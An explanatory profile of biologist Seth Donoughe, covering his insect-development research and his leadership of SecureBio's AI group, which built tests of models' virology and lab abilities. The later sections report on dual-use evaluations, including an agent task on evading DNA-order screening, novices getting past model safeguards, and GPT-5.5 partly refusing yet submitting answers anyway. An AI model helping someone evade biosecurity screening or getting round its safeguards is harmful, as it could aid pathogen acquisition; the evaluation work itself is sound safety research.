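# Seth Donoughe: from insect embryos to measuring what AI can do in biology

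## Education, posts and collaborators

Seth Donoughe is a biologist who studied how insects and their tissues take shape and later turned to measuring what artificial intelligence can do in biology. From 2024 to 2026 he worked at SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent catastrophic pandemics, and led its AI group. In mid-2026 he announced he was leaving for RAND, a policy research institute, but would remain an adviser to SecureBio.

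His original field is evolutionary developmental biology, the study of how the processes that build an organism from an egg evolve. At SecureBio he worked on large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that are trained on text, and often images, and that answer questions and carry out instructions.

### Training as a biologist

As an undergraduate at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, Donoughe studied the structure of dragonfly wings with Rachel Merz and the behaviour of anemones with Liz Vallen, according to his profile on the website of the Extavour Lab, where he did his doctorate. In 2011 he, Merz and two others published a paper from the wing project on resilin, a rubbery protein that affects how flexible the wings are.

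After graduating, he joined Stephen DiNardo's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania School of Medicine and moved into the genetics of fruit fly development. He studied planar polarity, which is how the cells in a flat sheet of tissue come to share a direction, so that the hairs on a fly's body, for example, all point the same way. In 2011 he and DiNardo published a paper on two of the genes involved. His entry in Neurotree, an online family tree of scientists and their supervisors, lists this job as a research assistantship but wrongly places DiNardo at Harvard, which is a reason to treat the entry's other details with some care.

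The dates of these early stages are approximate. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, his 2026 farewell post at SecureBio, Donoughe says he spent 16 years as a research biologist. Counting back from 2024 gives a start around 2008, which would leave about three years for the work in Pennsylvania before Harvard. It is unclear whether the 16 years include his undergraduate research.

Donoughe earned his doctorate in Organismic and Evolutionary Biology at Harvard under Cassandra Extavour, with a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Neurotree lists the years of his doctorate as 2011 to 2018, and his thesis is dated 15 May 2018.

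The thesis has five chapters, and four of them concern one animal, the cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus*. As Donoughe (2018), in *Germ cell specification, syncytial development, and egg diversity in insects*, describes them, they cover:

- a chemical signal that the cricket embryo needs in order to form germ cells, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm;
- a description of how the embryo develops, with time-lapse microscopy and an updated table of stages;
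- techniques for mounting and filming many embryos at once;
- the movements of nuclei in the newly fertilised egg, before cell membranes separate them;
- the evolution of insect eggs, studied through more than 10,000 published records of their size and shape.

Much of this is groundwork. The second and third chapters mostly make other measurements possible, and the fourth depends on both. For the fifth, the team had to assemble a dataset from other people's publications before it could test any idea about how eggs evolve. Donoughe's later job also consisted largely of building instruments, though to study something very different.

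Donoughe describes every chapter of his thesis as a joint effort with one or more colleagues. He and S. H. Church were joint first authors on the egg project, with B. A. S. de Medeiros and Extavour as the other authors. J. Hoffmann worked with him on the study of moving nuclei and on a model of the vein patterns in insect wings, which was published in 2018. The germ cell paper appeared in 2014, the description of the cricket embryo in 2015, the egg papers in 2019 and the study of nuclei in 2022, four years after his degree.

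By then Donoughe was at the University of Chicago. Extavour Lab's *Farewell and congratulations to Seth Donoughe, who is now a University Fellow* lists him as a University Fellow and Jane Coffin Childs postdoc. The second title comes from a private fund that supports young medical researchers. The notice is undated, but he finished his doctorate in 2018, which places the move in that year or later. Sally Horne-Badovinac and Edwin Munro supervised him, and he was still a postdoc in Chicago in February 2024.

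The Chicago papers were more about how cells work than about whole embryos. One from 2022 deals with how cells that migrate as a group align the protrusions they use to crawl, which is similar to the question of shared direction he had worked on with DiNardo. Another from the same year deals with waves and oscillations in the activity of a protein called RhoA in fertilised eggs. He also continued his insect work and was the sole author of a 2021 review article on insect eggs.

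### SecureBio and its AI group

None of those publications is about viruses, weapons or AI. SecureBio's work helps explain why it wanted him.

SecureBio's founder is Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped develop the gene drive, a method for spreading an engineered gene through a wild population. SecureBio's *Securing the future against catastrophic pandemics* sets out a programme with three parts: delay, detect and defend. Delay means making dangerous pathogens harder to obtain, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio helped start SecureDNA, a screening project that is now an independent Swiss foundation. Detection means reading large amounts of genetic material from sources such as wastewater, in the hope of catching a new pathogen that nobody knew to look for. SecureBio says this work began in 2021 as a project in Esvelt's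 research group. Defence means physical protection, such as better protective equipment and ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, but SecureBio no longer actively works on this part.

SecureBio took up AI work later, and at the start of 2024 the funding for it was precarious. *Call notes with SecureBio*, published by the donor advisory group SoGive, records a conversation on 30 January 2024 with Ben Mueller, then SecureBio's chief operating officer, and Tiffany Tzeng, its operations manager. SecureBio had assembled a small team of contractors and one in-house software engineer to build tests for AI companies. The AI work cost $700,000 every six months, and SecureBio's core funds could cover it only until March or April. Mueller and Tzeng did not think AI was likely to be a source of new pandemic risk yet, but they told SoGive that additional donations would do the most good in this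 area.

Mueller met Donoughe through an introduction the following month. In his part of Donoughe's farewell post, Mueller recalls that the companies building the most advanced models wanted help understanding what those models could do in biology, "for good and for ill". Donoughe's research in Chicago, building tools and computational models of how cells signal and form tissues, sounded relevant. Mueller writes that after a few meetings he knew he had found the person to lead the programme, and he credits Donoughe with scientific care and the energy to rally people behind a new discipline. A colleague's farewell tribute is likely to be generous, but this one shows that SecureBio was hiring for skill in measurement and looked elsewhere for expertise in viruses. Jasper Götting, a trained virologist, joined in spring 2024 to co-lead the group's first large test.

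SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* divides the group's work into measurement and mitigation. Measurement means testing whether a model could help someone reconstruct a dangerous pathogen or devise a new one. Mitigation covers ways to reduce any danger the tests reveal, such as removing the most hazardous knowledge from a model.

Both are difficult because much of biology is dual use, meaning the same knowledge or tools can serve beneficial research and deliberate harm. Someone who asks why a virus won't grow in a laboratory culture may be working on a vaccine, and a model that refuses all such questions is of little use to vaccine researchers.

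The group most often uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI models with one another and with people. A score of 40% is hard to interpret by itself, because the tasks might be easy or might be too hard for most specialists. So researchers also need an expert baseline, the score that qualified people reach on the same tasks under stated conditions. The conditions matter a good deal, since an expert with an afternoon and a search engine will do better than one with ten minutes and no search engine.

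Uplift is how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet alone. It comes closer than a benchmark score to what a biosecurity official wants to know. A model might beat experts on a written test but give a novice little practical help, perhaps because the novice doesn't know what to ask or can't carry out the instructions in the lab. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who lead the group, write in *2025 in Review* that how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk is an open question.

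TIME called Donoughe "a research scientist at SecureBio" in April 2025, in an article about the group's virology test. By December 2025, his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gave his title as Director of AI, and he used the same title when he signed SecureBio's annual review in February 2026. His title seems to have changed between April and December 2025, but no source gives the date. His job may not have changed much, since by Mueller's account he was there to lead the programme from the beginning.

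Mueller and Donoughe report that the group's headcount tripled in 2025. In early 2024 it had a few months of money, and a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving later let it plan further ahead. It worked under contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European Union's AI Office, and its staff briefed officials on national security and export controls. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI cited its tests in their safety documents.

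SecureBio got some of its money from the industry whose products it was testing. It licensed its tests to several AI companies, carried out evaluation projects with them, and received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. This is awkward for an evaluator, because a company can stop buying tests whose results it dislikes. SoGive reported in 2024 that SecureBio defended the arrangement by arguing that companies would otherwise probably rely on their own safety teams, which might do the job inadequately. That seems a reasonable argument for having outside testers, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The group's government contracts and philanthropic grants probably do more to reduce it, since that income doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill.

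### The 2026 handover and the move to RAND

Donoughe announced his departure in a post that SecureBio had published by 10 July 2026, but the exact day is uncertain. *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* (Tessa and Anemone, 2026), a newsletter on global catastrophic biological risks, included a long entry on SecureBio's recent work and did not mention a change of leadership. This suggests the news came out in June or early July, though the newsletter could easily have left it out.

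Donoughe writes that leaving SecureBio was his own decision and that he would happily have stayed. He decided to go because SecureBio's AI group lacks the institutional position and resources to coordinate between organisations or to prepare for possible disruption from fast technological change. At RAND he intends to work on "readiness" and on strengthening ties among the people who would have to act in an emergency. Mueller describes the focus as emergency preparedness.

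Neither of them gives a job title at RAND, a start date or a team name. The information about the announced move, including its stated purpose, comes from SecureBio's side, and his exact post is unconfirmed.

RAND, a nonprofit think tank based in Santa Monica, California, was already active in this field. When SoGive asked in January 2024 who else did work like SecureBio's, RAND was one of the two organisations mentioned. Two RAND researchers and three from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, which argued that existing efforts to test AI models for biological dangers fell well short of what was needed.

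Götting took over as Director of AI. He has a doctorate in virology from Hannover Medical School and, according to MATS, then worked on disinfecting air with ultraviolet light at Convergent Research. At SecureBio he had risen to Head of AI Research, and Donoughe calls him a close partner in every technical and strategic decision of the previous two years. Three senior colleagues support him: Andrew Liu leads applied research, Jon Sanders leads foundational research, and Samira Nedungadi runs engineering. Mueller takes some pride in having filled the director's post from within.

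Donoughe remains the group's Senior Advisor on Research & Policy. He expects to stay involved particularly in its study of AI systems whose scientific abilities exceed those of human experts.

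## Measuring insect wings, eggs and embryos

Three of the insect studies Donoughe began at Harvard deal with wing veins, the size and shape of eggs, and the movement of nuclei in early cricket embryos. All three appeared after he moved to Chicago. He and Jordan Hoffmann were joint first authors of the wing study.

### Vein patterns in wings

Donoughe had already worked on the mechanics of dragonfly wings. In *Resilin in Dragonfly and Damselfly Wings and Its Implications for Wing Flexibility* (2011), Donoughe, Crall and colleagues compared wing structure across species and used mechanical tests to study what lets the wings bend. The later study was about how the veins come to be where they are.

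A dragonfly's wing has long primary veins in the same places on the left and right wings and on every member of the species. A fine mesh of secondary veins runs between them and differs from wing to wing, even on the same insect. Both wings carry the same genes, so the genes presumably don't fix the position of each small vein, and some random process must play a part. Biologists know most about wing development in the fruit fly, which has no secondary veins, so that work was little help in explaining them.

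For *A simple developmental model recapitulates complex insect wing venation patterns* (2018), Hoffmann, Donoughe and colleagues assembled images of 468 wings from 232 species, nearly all of them dragonflies and damselflies. Most images were tracings from older publications, and some were new micrographs. The team's software outlined every closed patch between the veins, more than 150,000 of them, and calculated each patch's area and circularity. Circularity is the patch's area divided by the area of a circle with the same perimeter, so a circle scores 1 and a long sliver scores close to 0.

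When the team compared the left and right wings of one dragonfly, the individual patches didn't match, but the overall spread of patch sizes and shapes was very similar. So a good model needed to reproduce that spread but shouldn't be expected to reproduce the exact mesh.

The mesh looked like a Voronoi tessellation, which divides a sheet around scattered points so that each point gets all the space closer to it than to any other point. The borders between these regions form a mesh of polygons. If the points are evenly spaced, most of the polygons have five or six sides, much like the patches in the open parts of a dragonfly's wing.

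Hoffmann and colleagues turned this into a proposal about development, with four steps:

1. The primary veins form first and divide the young wing, a small pad of tissue, into regions.
2. Inhibitory centres arise at random within each region and settle into roughly even spacing. Each centre gives off a signal that prevents veins from forming nearby.
3. Secondary veins form where the signal is weakest, which is along the lines midway between neighbouring centres.
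4. The pad grows into the adult wing, stretching more in some directions than in others, and the mesh stretches with it.

The left and right wings start with different random scatters of centres, so they end up with different meshes. But because the centres spread out within regions of the same shape, the two wings have similar patches overall. The simulation spaced the centres using a standard geometric procedure, which moved each centre to the middle of its polygon, redrew the polygons and repeated. This procedure stands in for whatever the tissue does.

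The inhibitory signal is hypothetical. The team had not found a molecule that carries it, but thought it probably came from a reaction–diffusion process, a kind of chemical feedback that can generate evenly spaced spots from random noise. In December 2025, *Shared regulatory networks link vein positioning and eyespot ring formation in butterflies* still described a role for reaction–diffusion in dragonfly veins as a proposal.

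The simplest version of the model ignored growth and drew secondary veins straight onto an adult wing, and its patches came out too round. Adding growth corrected this, but the team then needed to know the shape of the young wing pad. They inferred it from the adult wing by looking for the pad shape that would make the patches as round as possible. This carries some risk of assuming the answer, since roundness was what the simple version had got wrong. As a check, the team used a published picture of a real wing pad from another dragonfly species, dissected before its secondary veins had formed. The stretching needed to get from that pad to the adult wing closely resembled the stretching they had calculated.

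A more serious problem was that the simulations took the number of centres in each region from the real wing. This number determined much of the result, because the patches came out wrong when the team changed it. The team therefore looked for another way to set the number, and found that patches tend to be larger near thicker primary veins. They measured this relationship in two dragonfly species and used it to simulate the wing of a third, without counting that wing's patches. The simulated wings differed from one another about as much as the real insect's left and right wings did. I would put most weight on this test if it covered more than one species.

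The model also reproduced most of the mesh in the wings of a grasshopper and a lacewing, which are only distant relatives of dragonflies. It made the patches along the trailing edge of their wings too round, and it failed more generally where patch size changes steeply across a region or where secondary veins line up end to end. Even a good match shows only that a simple rule can produce the pattern. Testing whether insects use that rule would take experiments on developing wings, which Hoffmann and colleagues left to future work.

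### Ten thousand descriptions of eggs

Entomologists had been describing insect eggs for 250 years, in different languages and with different conventions, but apparently nobody had combined the results. For *A dataset of egg size and shape* (2019), Church, Donoughe and colleagues examined 2,900 publications and found usable descriptions in 1,756. One program searched the text for passages that seemed to describe eggs, and a person checked each entry. Another program calculated an egg's shape from points a user marked on a published picture. The dataset contains 10,449 descriptions covering 6,706 species.

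The two main measurements were volume, which the team calculated as πlw²/6 from length *l* and width *w*, and aspect ratio, or length divided by width. The smallest egg, from a parasitic wasp, had a volume of 0.0000007 cubic millimetres. The largest, from a beetle, had a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, roughly 700 million times as large.

Measurement error matters little compared with such a large range. Reported egg lengths within a species typically varied by about 10%, which would change the volume by about a third. Shape was harder to measure. When the team tested its image tool on 24 artificial eggs of known shape, the aspect ratios of very long eggs were off by up to 12.5%, so it dropped the most extreme cases. Coverage was also uneven. For example, entomologists have often described the egg cases of cockroaches and mantises, but seldom the individual eggs inside.

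In *Insect egg size and shape evolve with ecology but not developmental rate* (2019), Church, Donoughe and colleagues used the dataset to test several old ideas about why eggs differ. Church and Donoughe contributed equally to assembling the data and designing the study. Church wrote the statistical code, and de Medeiros analyzed how the species are related.

Those relationships matter because species are not independent observations. Suppose a hundred beetle species have large eggs and develop slowly, while a hundred fly species have small eggs and develop fast. A graph of all two hundred species will show a strong link between egg size and development time. But all the beetles may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, in which case the two hundred points reflect a single coincidence. The team therefore used regressions that account for the resemblance between close relatives on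 the family tree. They ran each regression 100 times, drawing on many possible trees because the true one is uncertain.

Once the team allowed for the insect family tree, they found no statistically significant link between egg size and development time. Earlier researchers had reported that larger eggs take longer to develop, and a comparison of the new data that ignored the tree gave the same result. The apparent increase in egg size with genome size came entirely from one branch of the tree, specifically from grasshoppers, which have unusually large genomes and fairly large eggs.

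The data gave little more support to the general scaling laws. One theory held that larger eggs should be rounder, to save on shell, and another that they should be longer for their width, to fit through the mother's body. Across insects as a whole, larger eggs did tend to be longer for their width. But in beetles and their relatives, and in the group containing butterflies, moths and caddisflies, the data were consistent with no change in shape as eggs get larger. If the relationship between size and shape differs between groups, it can't be a universal geometric constraint.

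Where insects lay their eggs was a better guide to the eggs' size and shape. Different lineages have independently taken to laying in water or inside other animals many times. Church and colleagues modelled egg traits as drifting over time while being pulled towards a central value. Models with a separate central value for each way of laying fitted better than models with one value for all insects. Shifts to laying in water were associated with smaller, less elongated eggs, and shifts to laying inside animals with smaller, more lopsided ones. The team repeated the analysis 100 times with invented laying habits unrelated to the eggs, and found that the size of the dataset alone was unlikely to explain the result.

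This is good evidence that habitat matters, but it doesn't explain why eggs also vary among the many insects that lay them neither in water nor in animals.

The finding about development time is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The team counted a result as significant only if its p-value, the probability of seeing so strong a pattern if there were no real link, was below 0.01. The p-values for egg size and development time ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, so some would have counted as evidence for a link under the more common threshold of 0.05.

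Boisseau and Woods (2024), in *Resource allocation strategies and mechanical constraints drive the diversification*, studied the eggs of 208 species of stick and leaf insects and found that larger eggs did develop more slowly. They suggest that the 2019 study could have missed this pattern because it had development times for too few species, scattered across groups that differ in many other ways. I think they are probably right about stick insects, and their result makes it hard to treat the 2019 finding as a rule for insects in general. The two studies are closer on other points. Boisseau and Woods also found that laying habits affect egg shape, since species that bury or glue their eggs have longer ones than species that drop them.

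Donoughe stayed involved in this work from Chicago, co-writing *Repeated loss of variation in insect ovary morphology* (Church, de Medeiros and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether insects with larger eggs have fewer egg-producing compartments in their ovaries. After allowing for body size, they do on average, but again not in every group.

### Nuclei in the cricket embryo

Donoughe's first cricket paper was about how germ cells originate. In some animals, the mother puts material into the egg, and the cells that inherit it become germ cells. In others, signals from surrounding cells cause some cells to become germ cells, but experimental evidence for this had come only from vertebrates. *BMP signaling is required for the generation of primordial germ cells* (2014) showed that crickets also need such signals, from a family of proteins called BMPs. *The dynamic evolution of panarthropod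 germ cell specification mechanisms*, a 2026 review, notes that an undiscovered inherited factor remains formally possible even in mice, the standard example of germ cells formed through signaling.

In *Nuclear speed and cycle length co-vary with local density*, Donoughe, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied an earlier stage. At first, the nucleus of a fertilised cricket egg divides repeatedly without the egg splitting into separate cells. This produces a syncytium, a single large cell with many nuclei in shared cytoplasm. Most of the nuclei travel to the surface and form a single layer called the blastoderm, and cell membranes then close around them. The researchers wanted to know what moves the nuclei and how they end up evenly spread.

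The team used genetically modified crickets whose nuclei glow green. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates a thin slice of the embryo at a time, took three-dimensional images from several angles every 90 seconds for about eight hours. Software linked each nucleus to its position in the next image, and people corrected the mistakes. This gave the path and ancestry of each nucleus. The main dataset contains 310,741 position records. The team analysed only embryos that later hatched, which makes it less likely that the microscope had harmed them.

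In fruit flies, contractions at the egg's surface make the cytoplasm flow, which carries the nuclei along. If crickets worked the same way, a nucleus and the yolk granules beside it should drift together. In cricket embryos whose nuclei and cytoplasm both glowed, they generally did not drift together, and some nuclei moved past stationary granules. Flow should also carry neighbouring nuclei in similar directions, but they moved no more alike than distant ones. The team concluded that flow was not the main cause of the nuclei's movement in crickets.

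What did predict a nucleus's speed was how crowded it was. After each division, a nucleus moves fairly fast for 20 to 28 minutes, then almost stops for 10 to 20 minutes before dividing again. Donoughe and colleagues measured density as the number of nuclei within 150 micrometres and fitted this curve to the fast phase:

speed = v₀ · e^(−density/30.4)

v₀ is the speed the curve gives at a density of zero. The constant 30.4 sets how sharply a nucleus's speed falls as density rises. A rise of 30 density units multiplies the speed by e^(−30/30.4), or about 0.37, whatever the starting density. So if a nucleus at density 10 moves at 2 micrometres a minute, one at density 40 should move at about 0.75. In the slow phase the constant is 120.4, so the same rise in density multiplies the speed by about 0.78.

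The 90% confidence interval for 30.4 runs from 28.8 to 32.1, which would put the 37% between 35% and 39%. The true uncertainty is probably a little larger, because many of the records are repeated observations of the same nuclei and so aren't independent.

The curve showed that crowded nuclei moved slowest. This counted against another explanation, that nuclei push each other apart, because pushing should be strongest at close range and so should move crowded nuclei fastest. The team therefore tried a model in which each nucleus is pulled.

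In the model, a "cloud" grows from a point on the nucleus after each division, and every part of the cloud's surface pulls on that point. The nucleus blocks the cloud on one side, which makes the cloud lopsided and produces a net pull. Neighbouring clouds also block each other, so a nucleus with more space around it grows a larger cloud and moves into that space faster. The clouds represent fibres called microtubules, with motor proteins pulling on them, but the team had not directly observed these in cricket embryos.

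Simulated embryos had a crowding number of 26.8, fairly close to the 30.4 of real embryos. Some of the agreement was built in, because the team had used real embryos to set the top speed, the link between density and the time between divisions, and a slight drift towards the surface. They specified which matches therefore didn't count as confirmation. The simulation also reproduced the gradual fading of the bursts of speed as the embryo filled up, which was not built in.

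Nuclei might have been responding to the embryo's age or their position in it rather than to density, since density rises as the embryo ages and is higher in the middle than at the ends. To separate these effects, the team built a device that tightened a human hair around an embryo, pinching it to about a third of its normal radius. Nuclei started out in the rear compartment and became crowded earlier than usual. When embryos contained 200 nuclei, the median speed was 0.68 micrometres a minute in pinched embryos and 0.93 in the others. Speed had the same relationship to density in both groups. These densities came from flat images, so they can't be added to the curve above. Some nuclei later squeezed through into the empty front compartment, where they sped up and then slowed again as it filled.

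The experiment compared only three pinched embryos with three normal ones, but I find it persuasive because the nuclei responded to both more and less crowding. It is better evidence that local density controls their speed than that pulling is the reason, because another mechanism with the same sensitivity to crowding could produce the same result.

The pulling model also has limits. Simulated nuclei kept moving into gaps after reaching the surface, whereas real ones tend to stay in place, perhaps because something anchors them. When the team gave the simulation the shape of a locust egg, it got some features right but put the densest cluster of nuclei in the wrong place. It failed with a fruit fly egg, which fits the evidence that flow matters in flies.

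### Crawling cells in the fly ovary

As a postdoc in Chicago, Donoughe also studied how neighbouring cells affect each other's movement. In the fruit fly's ovary, a closed sheet of cells crawls around each developing egg. The sheet has no front edge, and so no leader cells, yet all the cells move in the same direction. In *Fat2 polarizes the WAVE complex in trans to align cell protrusions* (2022), Williams, Donoughe and colleagues traced this coordination to Fat2, a protein at the rear of each cell. Fat2 concentrates the machinery for building protrusions at the front of the cell behind, which aligns the protrusions across the sheet.

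The recorded lengths showed no natural cutoff for what counted as a protrusion, so the team set one at the 98th percentile of lengths in tissue treated with a drug that nearly abolishes protrusions. By that standard, some sheets without Fat2 had about as many protrusions as normal sheets, but the protrusions pointed in inconsistent directions and the sheets did not move. Small patches of cells without Fat2 could still move along with normal neighbours, but their protrusions were also misdirected, so the loss of direction was not just a result of the sheet having stopped.

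## Testing AI models' biological abilities at SecureBio

At SecureBio, Donoughe worked on tests of what AI models know about laboratory work, what novices can do with the models' help, and what AI agents can do alone. An AI agent is an LLM with tools, such as a code interpreter, so it can carry out a task in many steps.

All of these were team projects. Jasper Götting, Pedro Medeiros and Jon Sanders are the first three of nine authors on the Virology Capabilities Test. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and Christina Knight of Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, led the study of novices. Andrew Liu, Samira Nedungadi and Bryce Cai led ABC-Bench, the test of agents. Donoughe is one of 19 authors on the novice study and the last author on the virology test and ABC-Bench, a position biologists usually give to whoever supervised the work.

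### Practical virology questions

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and published it in April 2025. A typical question describes a virus, the cells it is growing in, the conditions and what has gone wrong, and asks for the most likely cause.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team chose the questions. Sixty-eight virologists, with nearly six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own labs. Other virologists reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who wrote them. The team then removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. The team also left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too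 hazardous.

Each question in the multiple-choice version lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer selects all the true ones and no false ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which reused the test, reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except LLMs and colleagues.

Experts averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Those scores come from different selections of questions. In a more informative comparison, using only the questions each expert answered, o3 beat 94% of the experts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the test came out, also beat the median expert.

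The strict scoring helps explain why the experts did so badly. As an invented example, suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the expert gets the whole question right 0.78⁶, or about 23%, of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 87% of the time would score 0.87⁶, or about 43%, so a modest advantage on each statement could nearly double the score.

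Another possible reason is the answer key, which records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse at identifying that consensus than the team had expected. Models are good at it, probably because they have learned from the writing of many specialists. This would make them useful to someone whose experiment has failed, but a model could also lose marks for a correct answer when the key is wrong. The team did find a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that scores on some other biology tests had levelled off well below 100%, which suggests errors in those tests' questions or answers.

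The experts were also not allowed to consult colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask others in the lab, so the test compares a model with an expert who has less help than usual.

In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the assessment, so the result reflects the model's ability and not necessarily the help the public would get.

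In mid-2026, Mueller described the successor test, VCT-2, as "soon to be released" in his part of the farewell post. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), used a version dated 24 July 2026 in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has 279 questions, of which Reflection AI used only the 107 without images. Experts scored 21.1% on those, and the best of 13 open-weight models scored 56.4%. These scores can't be compared directly with those on the original test because the questions differ.

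The group also built World Class Biology, a set of 96 free-response questions that require rare expertise. Experts score under 15% on it, while GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%.

### How AI companies responded

Chow reported in TIME, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, that the team sent its VCT results to the major AI companies months before publication. In February 2025 xAI published a risk framework in which it acknowledged the work and said it would "potentially utilize" safeguards, such as training its Grok model to decline harmful requests. The Center for AI Safety later wrote that xAI had added safeguards because of the paper, but Chow reported only that xAI had said it intended to. The Center had helped create the test, so it had some interest in showing that the test had made a difference.

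OpenAI told Chow that it had released o3 and o4-mini with new protections against biological misuse, and that these had flagged and blocked 98.7% of unsafe biological conversations in a thousand hours of adversarial testing. Anthropic included VCT scores in the safety documents for its models but proposed no specific measures in response. Google declined to comment.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director and a co-author of the test, said it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. He wanted them to limit unfiltered models to trusted researchers. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected that voluntary action leaves out any company that chooses not to act. He wanted governments to require testing before release.

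### What novices can do with AI models

To measure uplift, Zhang and colleagues compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. The tasks came from eight sets, including VCT, SecureBio's similar tests on molecular biology and human pathogens, and longer tasks that involved programming. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

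Only ten of the study's 57 participants did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Most of the ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and did the programming tasks, and most of them did one task under one condition.

Participants with AI access could use several models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team added Claude Opus 4 after Anthropic released it halfway through the study.

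The headline result was that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for every wrong one. If novices without AI got 5% of answers right, or 1 right for every 19 wrong, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean 4.16 right for every 19 wrong, or 18%. Multiplying the 5% itself by 4.16 would slightly overstate the effect, giving about 21%. The difference is much larger from a starting point of 30%, where the odds ratio gives 64% but multiplying the percentage gives an impossible 125%.

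The study's own estimate, adjusted for variation in the data, was that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. For a starting accuracy of 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to a final accuracy between 12% and 27%.

On VCT questions, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. On the human pathogen test, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, compared with 31.0% for experts. Novices with AI beat the experts on all but one of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%.

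AI didn't help on every task. On a long virology task, novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups had received the main scientific paper behind the task, so AI had less to add. The team had also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, which makes this result harder to interpret. Both groups scored zero on a task about screening DNA orders.

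Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as novices with AI. But novices with AI beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%. The novices seem to have relied on the models too little, since those who deferred to them more tended to do better. If so, people could get more help from existing models by learning to use them better.

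Participants knew whether they had AI, because there is no placebo for an LLM. Some may have tried less hard when they didn't have it. Most of those doing written tasks were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, which gave them little reason to cheat or to persist. The platform recorded AI use on its own system but couldn't detect use elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is the share whose written comments showed no sign of such difficulty when the team analysed them with an LLM. However, some participants may have run into refusals without mentioning them, and many of the tasks were ordinary biology that a model would have little reason to refuse.

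### What AI agents can do alone

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, tested eight models as agents, with access to programming tools and, for some tasks, web search. The three tasks represent steps that someone might take to obtain a dangerous DNA sequence, although two of them are also routine laboratory work:

- Fragment Design: design short pieces of DNA that a lab can order and join into a longer sequence.
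- Screening Evasion: get past the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.
- Liquid Handling Robot: write code that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA.

The team chose tasks that a computer program could score against fixed criteria, with partial credit. It ran each model ten times on each task. For comparison, it recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, plus at least a year of molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total.

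| Task | Mean expert score ± standard error | Number of experts | Range of model scores | Models with a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.33 ± 0.12 | 12 | 0.70–1.00 | 8 |
| Screening Evasion | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 13 | 0.39–0.78 | 4 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 9 | 0.51–1.00 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. For Screening Evasion, this can apply only to the four models with a score, because three others refused every attempt and another refused more than 90% of them.

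The expert samples were small. For Fragment Design, the range within two standard errors of the mean is about 0.09 to 0.57, so the average for experts in general is quite uncertain. The experts' scores also varied a lot. Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.39 on Screening Evasion was well above the experts' mean, but only at the 54th percentile of the experts.

The experts probably could have done better too. They earned $200 per task if they made a reasonable effort. For someone who used the full five hours, that was $40 an hour, less than the $50 Zhang and colleagues paid their novice programmers. A flat fee also gives people little reason to spend another hour checking their work. The experts also had to write Python for jobs a biologist might normally do by hand or with a dedicated design tool. Some made coding errors, so part of the gap between them and the models reflects programming skill.

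The model scores are also harder to interpret because they leave out refused attempts. This makes sense for measuring ability, since a model that refuses a task might still be able to do it, but the remaining attempts can be few and unrepresentative. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused more than half of its Fragment Design attempts and scored a perfect 1.00 on the rest. A model can also refuse and still give some help. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the model wholly or partly refused 23% of Screening Evasion attempts but typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway.

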